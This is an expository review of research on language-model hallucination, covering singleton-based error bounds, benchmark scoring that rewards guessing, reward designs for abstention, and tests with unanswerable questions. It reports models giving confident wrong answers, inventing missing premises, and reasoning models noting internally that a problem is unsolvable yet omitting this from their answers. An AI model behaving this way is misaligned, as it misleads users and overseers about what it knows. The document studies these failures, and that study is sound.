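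The proof deals separately with responses above and below the threshold. The rule wrongly labels every error above the threshold as valid. Errors make up half the test, divided equally among them, so each error accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the model writes each error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. Above the threshold, the model therefore writes errors at least twice as often as the rule mislabels them.

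Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are valid responses to which the model gives too little probability. Their share of the source text is twice their share of the test, because the source supplies half the test. The model must produce low-probability responses as often as the source contains them, to within δ. Valid responses can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output below the threshold, since there are |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest of that low-probability output must be errors. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the bound.

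For example, suppose people ask a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often. The source always gives a date, but the training text is only a sample from it and covers 800 of the people. The model answers correctly for those 800. For the other 200, the rule can't distinguish the right date from wrong ones, so it misjudges about half the test items about them, and err_iiv over all 1,000 people is 10%. Doubling this gives 20%. The number of errors in the model's answers depends on what it does when asked about the other 200.

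| What the model does with the 200 unknown dates | Errors | δ | Minimum from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability over all 365 days | 19.9% | 0% | 19.5% |
| Picks one day and gives it all the probability | about 19.9% | about 20% | none |
| Answers "I don't know" | 0% | 20% | none |

The bound is almost exact for the model that spreads its probability across days. The model that commits to one day and the model that abstains both have a large δ, so the bound no longer guarantees errors, but only the model that abstains avoids them. A model has to be miscalibrated to avoid these errors, but most kinds of miscalibration don't prevent them.

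Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model wrote its high-probability responses too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of the loss's slope with respect to this factor is exactly δ. So δ must be close to zero once training has reached a minimum of the loss, provided the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment. A model can have a small δ without knowing any of the facts, as it does when it guesses uniformly over 365 birthdays.

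### Estimating how much is missing

Applying the bound to a real model requires knowing how many facts its training text lacks. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates this from singleton facts, those that appear exactly once in the text.

Suppose a sample contains ten sentences about birthdays. Three give Ada's, three give Ben's, two give Cleo's, one gives Dev's and one gives Eva's. Two of the ten sentences state singleton facts, which appear only once, so the next birthday sentence from the same source has an estimated 20% chance of being about someone new. The reason is that if we remove one of the ten at random and treat it as the next sentence, its person will be missing from the other nine only if it was Dev's or Eva's, which happens two times in ten.

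Ten sentences are far too few for a reliable estimate. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, a million sentences would put the estimate within about half a percentage point of the true value, with 95% confidence.

The guarantee requires independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Deleting repeated sentences would ruin the estimate, because Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eva would each appear once, and the formula would give a 100% chance that the next sentence is about someone new. Kalai and Vempala note that developers work hard to remove duplicates from training text. If this removes repeated facts, counting the facts that appear once in the cleaned text would overstate how much is missing.

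### From 20% singletons to about 20% errors

The theorem about singletons concerns arbitrary facts, meaning that each question has one right answer chosen at random and independently of all the others. Other people's birthdays then give no help with Mia Holdner's. Since training never used her date, one can imagine someone drawing it from a hat after training has finished. Whatever the network has learned, its judgement of her possible dates is no better than a coin toss. The rule therefore misjudges about half the test items on unseen facts, and doubling that gives the whole unseen share. The Good–Turing estimate replaces the unseen share with the singleton share, sr. The result holds with at least 99% probability:

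err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term is an allowance for unlikely samples. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, each question has 364 wrong dates, and the model is perfectly calibrated. With a billion examples, the allowance is 0.5 percentage points and the minimum error rate is 18.9%. With a million, the allowance is 11.8 points and the minimum is 7.7%. With ten thousand, the formula gives no minimum above zero. The typical error rate would still be near 20% in all three cases, because the allowance is for unlikely samples. Kalai and colleagues used the 20% figure as an illustration and did not measure it in any real training text.

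The singleton share is a share of training examples, not of people. In the ten-sentence sample, singletons make up 20% of the sentences but 40% of the people. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up, so a 20% rate doesn't mean that the model is wrong about one person in five.

In the theory, singletons only indicate how many other facts never appeared in the training data. This doesn't mean that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorizes every date it has seen, even once, and guesses only the rest. Apart from sampling error, its error rate is just below the singleton share, so no proof could raise the theory's minimum error rate by much. Real networks can also forget a date they saw only once in training, which would add errors.

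Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The theorem allows any share of the text's answers to a question to be "I don't know", and a calibrated model reproduces that share. But the share depends on what the writers knew, not on which facts the model has learned. If writers say they don't know someone's birthday 30% of the time, a calibrated model that has never seen the date will abstain 30% of the time and guess the other 70%.

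### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the reading of their title that hallucination is unavoidable. Their result concerns calibrated models, and post-training can reduce hallucination at some cost in calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would be terrible at predicting text. Post-training can likewise move an assistant toward saying "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, though scoring that rewards guesses works against this, as the next section explains.

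Part of the dispute comes from confusing whether a model ever hallucinates with how often it does. Most language models give every string of text at least a tiny probability, so they would eventually produce a falsehood, but this matters little in practice if it happens once in a billion answers.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, treat whether a model hallucinates separately from how often it does. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. They use Kalai and Vempala's original setting, in which the model writes without a prompt, false statements far outnumber true ones, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In this setting, a model with an innovation rate above zero will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, because it cannot pick out the few true statements among the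 unseen ones.

They also show that if at most K statements can be true and 364K statements are unseen, then with 95% probability at least 94.5% of the new statements a model makes are false. Giving up calibration doesn't help unless the model also stops making new statements. The model can still abstain, because "I don't know" isn't a new statement if that phrase is in its training data.

Das and Srivastava also show when one of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bounds stops guaranteeing any hallucination. Under the same assumptions, the bound subtracts at least K(n + 1)/|U| from the minimum hallucination rate, where n is the number of training documents and |U| is the number of unseen statements. If |U| = 364K, the subtraction reaches 100% at 363 documents. This could wrongly suggest that enough training text would end hallucination. Kalai and Vempala had removed the dependence on n by also assuming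 that all unseen statements are equally frequent on average, but Das and Srivastava remove it without that assumption.

Their lower bound on hallucination becomes very weak when they restate it in terms of the share of facts missing from the training data. The minimum rate is then roughly that share divided by K + 1. If 20% is missing and there are a million true statements, a calibrated model is guaranteed to hallucinate only about 0.00002% of the time. Their work therefore shows, under weaker assumptions, that hallucination exists, but it gives a useful rate only if we can measure how often the model innovates.

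Their result also depends partly on their definitions. They count a true statement as a hallucination if the source could never contain it, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia counts as false. In their main experiment, they trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate was close to the share of outputs that a person or one of four language models judged not to be a review. This is weak evidence for the link with truth, because a sentence can read like a review and be false.

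### Experiments that vary the singleton share

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often facts repeated in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and each model learned from 10,000 such lists. As the share of lists that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

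Hallucination rose with the singleton share, as the theory predicts, but the share alone doesn't predict how often a model hallucinates. If every example is a singleton, a calibrated model should hallucinate almost all the time, but these bigram models did so only half the time. The theory's lower bound on hallucination subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton share, probably because bigram models often reproduce whole training examples.

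Some of the hallucinations also occurred because a bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can give the wrong year even for a film that appears many times in the training data. And when more of the 10,000 examples are repeats, there are fewer different films to mix up, so the experiment changed both the singleton share and the variety of the data.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two of the T5 type and two of the GPT-2 type, on invented biographies. Training sets with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. Next, using data with 28% singletons, they deliberately miscalibrated a model by repeating 5% of the examples ten times during the last part of training. The smallest model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

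This reduction is a poor guide to current assistants. Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, whose general design is closer to that of today's assistants. Early repetition reduced it in those models, but only by 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect in any of the four models.

The 40% also refers to what the model writes without a prompt. A model that keeps returning to its most familiar facts will write fewer false statements without learning anything new. When Miao and Kearns asked for specific facts, the small T5 model's accuracy stayed roughly where it was before the repetition, while ordinary training kept improving it. The repetition would therefore not help someone asking for an obscure birthday. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may become more likely to produce the repeated examples.

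Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that discoveries, like hallucinations, are statements absent from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, every unseen statement has the same tiny chance of being true, which leaves almost no room for discoveries. This is clearly wrong for mathematics. In 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that did not appear in any training text.

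Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes more plausible than the rest. If each statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, the statements a model draws from it will include, on average, one hallucination for every discovery.

Researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose a chemical formula for a material with given properties. They trained the models on formulas from a November 2024 copy of a materials database and tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. A singleton was a combination of chemical elements that occurred only once in the training set. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, both models found more of the new materials. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-20b on 2024 materials left out of its training, and its discoveries and hallucinations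 both increased with the share of singletons.

Another experiment separated the effect of singletons from that of variety, which Miao and Kearns had not done. Every training set had 10,000 examples covering the same 5,000 combinations of elements, but the share of singletons varied from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still increased as that share rose. The relationship disappeared when gpt-oss-20b was trained on its second-stage data three or five times, and this repetition also made the model less well calibrated.

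These results test the singleton bound only indirectly. Each singleton is a group of materials rather than a single fact. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, both count as hydrogen–oxygen. Both models had also learned from huge amounts of other text, where a "singleton" may appear many times. The experiments do suggest that a model trained only on well-repeated facts may produce fewer new truths as well as fewer new falsehoods.

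### Errors with other causes

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton bound doesn't explain them. The title of a published article usually appears many times, for instance on its author's website, in a CV and in other articles, so singletons should be rare and the minimum error rate low. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is consistent with the bound, which gives only a minimum, but it means that a model can get a fact wrong even when the fact appears often in its training data.

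Facts that follow from rules are outside the theory too. A model can learn to compare numbers without ever having seen that 572 is less than 120,523, so a missing example doesn't necessarily cause an error. When errors occur, the model's design may be the reason. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word based on the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If sentences about men and women are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much training text it has.

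The miscounted letters in DEEPSEEK probably have a similar cause. Kalai and colleagues note that the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out in its reasoning and counts correctly. If DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar training data, the difference between their answers comes from the model rather than from missing facts.

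Many facts are partly predictable. A person's first name gives some clue to their decade of birth, and Kalai and Vempala observe that models might hallucinate less about people whose lunches are predictable. Real training text also contains errors, although the theory assumes it doesn't. Repetition makes these errors worse, because a common misconception appears in the training data much as a well-supported fact does.

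## How scoring rewards a guess

A pretrained model asked for someone's birthday gives a date whether or not it has learned the right one, and post-training only partly corrects this. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still do this because of how developers score them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer.

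### The threshold for answering

Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday and gives one point for the right date and nothing for a wrong date or for abstaining. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and will outscore a model that admits it doesn't know. The same reasoning applies to any test scored this way in which each question has an answer that would earn the point. However little the model knows, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer earns more on average than abstaining.

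A test can remove this advantage by penalising errors. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

which is above zero only when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 1/2, a penalty of 3 gives 3/4, and a penalty of 9 gives 9/10. An ordinary test has no penalty, so the threshold is zero and any guess that might be right raises the expected score. The table shows the average score for answering.

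| Chance of being right | L = 0 (answer above 0%) | L = 1 (above 50%) | L = 3 (above 75%) | L = 9 (above 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Rewarding abstention can set the same threshold as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%, just as it does with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues rewarded abstention in their main experiment because they think this version is easier to understand.

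The threshold works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right, a point *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes about an equivalent scoring rule. A model that estimates its chance at 95% when it is really 60% will answer even with a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, and will lose 3 points on average each time.

### Similar accuracy, very different errors

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues wanted models to get as many questions right as possible without attempting those they were unsure of. But reports of SimpleQA results often lead with accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions not attempted.

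Kalai and colleagues ran the test on two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They asked the questions once without mentioning the scoring, and once after telling the models that only right answers would count and that they should never abstain.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
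| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the scoring wasn't mentioned, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini would come out ahead if each wrong answer lost even a tenth of a point. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues had published figures from OpenAI's own evaluation, which differed somewhat but showed the same pattern. In that evaluation, o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while GPT-5-mini in its thinking mode was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

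GPT-5-mini's abstentions were well chosen. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred, getting roughly 6 more right and 56 more wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the new guesses were right. Those few right guesses still put it ahead of o4-mini on accuracy. Even when it isn't told to guess, GPT-5-mini isn't cautious enough for every purpose. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would score about −5 points per hundred questions, slightly worse than never answering.

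### Hiding the scoring rule and stating it

A developer can reduce errors by making a model abstain more, but the model may then look less capable. Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule in the prompt would solve this problem. They call the rule an open rubric if the prompt states it and a closed rubric if it doesn't.

In February 2026 they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those produced by a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the answers were consistent. The method returned the first answer if they were, and "I don't know" if they weren't. It relies on invented answers often changing from one attempt to the next, as the birthdays did.

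Each cell below shows the average score without the consistency check, then with it.

| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
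| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The second column shows the score after subtracting a point for each wrong answer, so the difference between the columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut that share from about 44% to 14% but also reduced right answers from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but it would move GPT-5 down a leaderboard based on accuracy.

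When the researchers stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, but the improvement at L = 0 came from a different procedure. There, the researchers instructed the model never to abstain, so they had it choose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether the answers agreed. A developer could also use that procedure to raise accuracy on an ordinary test. The experiment shows that a system given the rule can guess when guessing helps its score and abstain when it doesn't, so its developer no longer has to choose one behaviour for every test. It doesn't show that stating the rule lets a system abstain more without ever lowering its score.

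Even without the check, all four models scored higher at L = 1 when told about the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess, which narrowed GPT-5's lead from 12 points to 4. Claude had looked less knowledgeable on the ordinary test partly because it abstained more often.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues found that abstention rose with the stated threshold in all cases but one, though not enough to bring the scores up to zero.

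### What popular benchmarks reward

The argument about incentives matters only if influential tests use right-or-wrong scoring. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice knowledge tests), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Some multiple-choice tests don't include it as an option, and on SWE-bench an admission of uncertainty scores the same as faulty code.

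WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, was the exception. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A grader following these instructions could therefore score an invented answer higher than an honest "I don't know".

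Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. Some tests do reward abstention. The large collection behind one of the four leaderboards includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, and the AA-Omniscience benchmark counts wrong answers separately. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding such measures will have little effect while the main leaderboards reward guessing, so they propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored. They acknowledge one drawback: users rarely say how serious an error would be. A model could therefore do well with stated rules and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use.

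### From scores to habits

Leaderboard scores affect models indirectly, by influencing which training data, methods and versions of a model developers keep. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. But if developers compare two versions by accuracy, they are more likely to release the one that guesses more.

Reinforcement learning can apply the same rule more directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes the usual reward for problems with checkable answers as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing sometimes earns a reward under this scheme and abstaining never does, so training makes the model more likely to guess.

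Fine-tuning can teach a similar habit without any scores. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, some of which contained facts it didn't know. It learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it learned them, it began to make more errors about facts it had known. Stopping the training early avoided many of these errors. One plausible explanation is that such examples teach a model to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

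In a related study the same year, Katie Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. If those examples said "I don't know", the model tended to say so too. Both studies used models that are now old, but the difficulty they identified remains. The people who write answers for fine-tuning usually know the facts and can't easily tell which ones the model has learned.

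Human preferences may also encourage guessing. Developers often ask people to compare two replies, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined datasets of such comparisons in 2024 and found that people were biased against replies that expressed uncertainty. Training on these preferences could teach a model to sound certain, though the finding doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from human ratings.

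A later study, Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), offers some indirect support. It compared successive training stages of four families of open models. Between fine-tuning and preference training, the models' confidence in their multiple-choice answers rose by about 9 percentage points on average relative to their accuracy, which hardly changed. This happened in all four families, but Moon did not study the raters, so something else about preference training could have caused it.

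### Rewarding "I don't know"

If training rewards produce the habit of guessing, changing them should weaken it. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested this with two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. During reinforcement learning, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a reward r, which the researchers varied.

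Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when 2p − 1 > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. The table shows this threshold and the share of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| r | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
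| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Neither model abstained at r = −0.5 (top row), as the threshold predicts. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so at that reward abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing. Both models abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose.

Before this training, Qwen with the "I don't know" option answered 65% of questions correctly and 27% incorrectly. After training at r = 0.3, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 17 fewer right ones. Under the training rule, this was still an improvement, because the model had stopped answering questions that it got right only about half the time, well below the 65% threshold. Measured by accuracy alone, it would look like a serious loss.

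Granite's result at r = 0.3 is different, because abstaining on every question wasn't the best policy. At r = 0, it was right on about 71% of the questions it still answered. Answering questions like those would have scored better than abstaining at r = 0.3 too, so training had made it abstain too often. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the change from answering everything to answering nothing is far too large to be chance.

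Reinforcement learning also can't reward a behaviour that the model never produces. Before this training, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, and rewards alone did not teach it to do so. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on medical questions, with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Originally, it got 46% right and 54% wrong, and almost never abstained.

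When Jha and colleagues used "I don't know" as the training answer only for questions the model had answered wrongly, it ended up with just 21% right and 34% wrong, although Kang and colleagues' results suggest that choosing examples by what the model knew should have worked better. Jha and colleagues suspect that this fine-tuning made the model abstain so often, on about 60% of questions, that it couldn't recover.

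Mohamadi and colleagues found a much better trade-off on harder mathematics problems with a newer small model, Qwen3.5 4B. They trained separate versions with different penalties and tested each on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts per problem. Without a penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers, to 6.25%, and lowered accuracy by only one point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and got only about 63% right. On logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, a different small model learned to abstain on everything, much as Granite had.

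### Models that know the penalty and still guess

One objection to the incentive explanation is that models often keep guessing after being told the penalty for a wrong answer. If they guess because guessing scores well, stating a different scoring rule should change their behaviour.

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer often changes their behavior very little. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even when more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also tried penalties up to 100, at which a model should answer only if it is about 99% confident. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their willingness to answer changed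 much.

Wang and colleagues then applied a simple rule that withheld a model's answer if its stated confidence was below L/(1 + L). On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of at least 10, this raised the scores of all ten models. Their stated confidence therefore contained useful information that they weren't using when they decided whether to answer. But it was also too high, so even with the rule all ten models scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

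A high abstention rate alone is poor evidence that a model is following the scoring rule, because the model may be responding to the prompt's wording instead of the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the scoring rule from the *Nature* paper. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention or leave it unchanged. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so Moon's result may not apply to them.

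These results refute the idea that a model works out the best strategy from whatever scoring rule appears in the prompt. They are weaker evidence against the claim about training, because a habit built by reinforcement learning may not change when one sentence in a prompt describes a new rule. The experiments that changed the training reward did change how often models abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to handle several penalties, stating the penalty in each prompt. The model adjusted in the right direction but only weakly, and it did worse than models trained for a single penalty.

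The broader claim that popular benchmarks are a main reason today's assistants guess has weaker support. Small training experiments show that rewards can change how often a model abstains, but they don't measure how much leaderboards influence large developers. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it although it scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. Developers can therefore accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors, even if leaderboards discourage it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists scoring as only one of four sources of hallucination, alongside theoretical limits, flawed or missing data, and the trade-off between creativity and accuracy. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

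Better scoring would give developers a reason to train for abstention, but the model also needs a reliable way to tell when to abstain. Moon tried asking each model in a separate chat whether its answer was correct, then converting its response into a probability. Withholding answers whose probability fell below a threshold made the models more selective. They answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon set up the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another with more obscure subjects, the models answered too often at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than if they had never answered.

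## Questions that have no answer

When a model invents a birthday, it doesn't know the date and answers anyway. Questions that nobody could answer isolate the second fault, because even a model with perfect knowledge should decline them. A model that answers one either didn't notice that the question has no answer or noticed and answered regardless.

Some of these questions leave out information needed to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg. Other questions rest on a false or impossible premise, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A question can also cite fabricated evidence, such as a study that never took place, or refer to a picture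 or file that the user never supplied, for instance by asking for the highest value in a missing chart.

If a question asks for a dog's dose without giving its weight, a model that guesses the weight could still be right by luck, but no speed it gives for a winged leopard could be right. A good reply asks for the dog's weight or points out that leopards have no wings, and both replies count as abstention.

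### Twenty datasets and twenty models

Kirichenko and colleagues, mostly at Meta, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. They sorted the questions on which a model should abstain into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, answers that may be out of date, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. For three of the datasets, they took published mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. If the problem about Oliver's kiwis were cut in the same way, only "How many kiwis does Oliver have?" would remain.

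The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama, all now old. The main score is recall, the share of questions that called for abstention on which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions about things like future events and unsolved problems, but nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed everything about the patient. Increasing the size of Llama from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to average recall, so the larger model's extra knowledge did not make it better at abstaining.

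These scores depend on a small language model that judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Its instructions included the correct label for each question, with a warning not to rely on it much. Seeing the label could have biased its judgments in the models' favour.

The group of questions with out-of-date answers measures something slightly different from the rest. The answers changed between October and December 2024, after the models were trained. These questions look like any others, so a model without web access can infer only that an answer might have changed, not that it has. A model with a search engine could look up the current answers.

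### More reasoning, less abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, declined to answer less often than the ordinary assistants from which their developers had made them. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning training helps most. When a problem left out necessary information, one of the two models, s1, sometimes invented it and then solved the problem.

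Allowing s1 to reason for longer made it more accurate on problems with an answer. On problems without one, it abstained about as often as before in one dataset and less often in another. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't state this in their output.

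The 24% is an average over two pairs of models, not all twenty models. Both reasoning models had also learned mainly by imitating written examples of reasoning, so the figure provides little direct evidence about the effect of rewards. Tülu 3, a family of open models, provides better evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced abstention, as we would expect if training rewarded only right answers, which is the usual practice.

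Given a prompt that described when not to answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little loss of precision. So they could recognise more of these questions than their default behaviour suggested. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying weakness, and a later experiment with impossible premises supports this doubt.

### Calculating with an impossible premise

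In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) took the same 100 school problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had turned into templates, altered them in seven ways, and gave the results to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model phi4-mini. Six of these changes kept the right answer the same: paraphrase, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The two strongest models coped well with all six except when the conflicting instructions were at their most forceful.

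The seventh change made the problem unanswerable, in one of five ways. A language model graded each reply, giving 1 for clearly rejecting the question, 0.75 for expressing uncertainty, 0.25 for neither answering nor flagging the problem, and 0 for a confident answer. The table pairs Golsefid's scores with invented examples.

| Problem with the question | Example | Average score, range over models |
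|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Oliver picks some kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. How many does he have? | 0.92–0.95 |
| Fabricated evidence | By the Harlow kiwi theorem, Oliver's 58 kiwis will double. How many will he have? | 0.78–0.90 |
| Value not yet knowable | Oliver has 58 kiwis and will pick more in 2040. How many will he have then? | 0.36–0.74 |
| Made-up entity | Oliver swaps 58 kiwis for zorvels at two kiwis each. How many zorvels does he get? | 0.33–0.67 |
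| Impossible premise | A box holds only 10 kiwis. Oliver takes 14 out of it and eats half of them. How many does he eat? | 0.07–0.08; phi4-mini 0.47 |

In the last example, 14 ÷ 2 = 7, but nobody can take 14 kiwis out of a box of 10. A model scores 0 for replying "7" and 1 for pointing out the contradiction. The 389 unanswerable questions work out to roughly 80 per row, so the three larger models each rejected only about six impossible premises.

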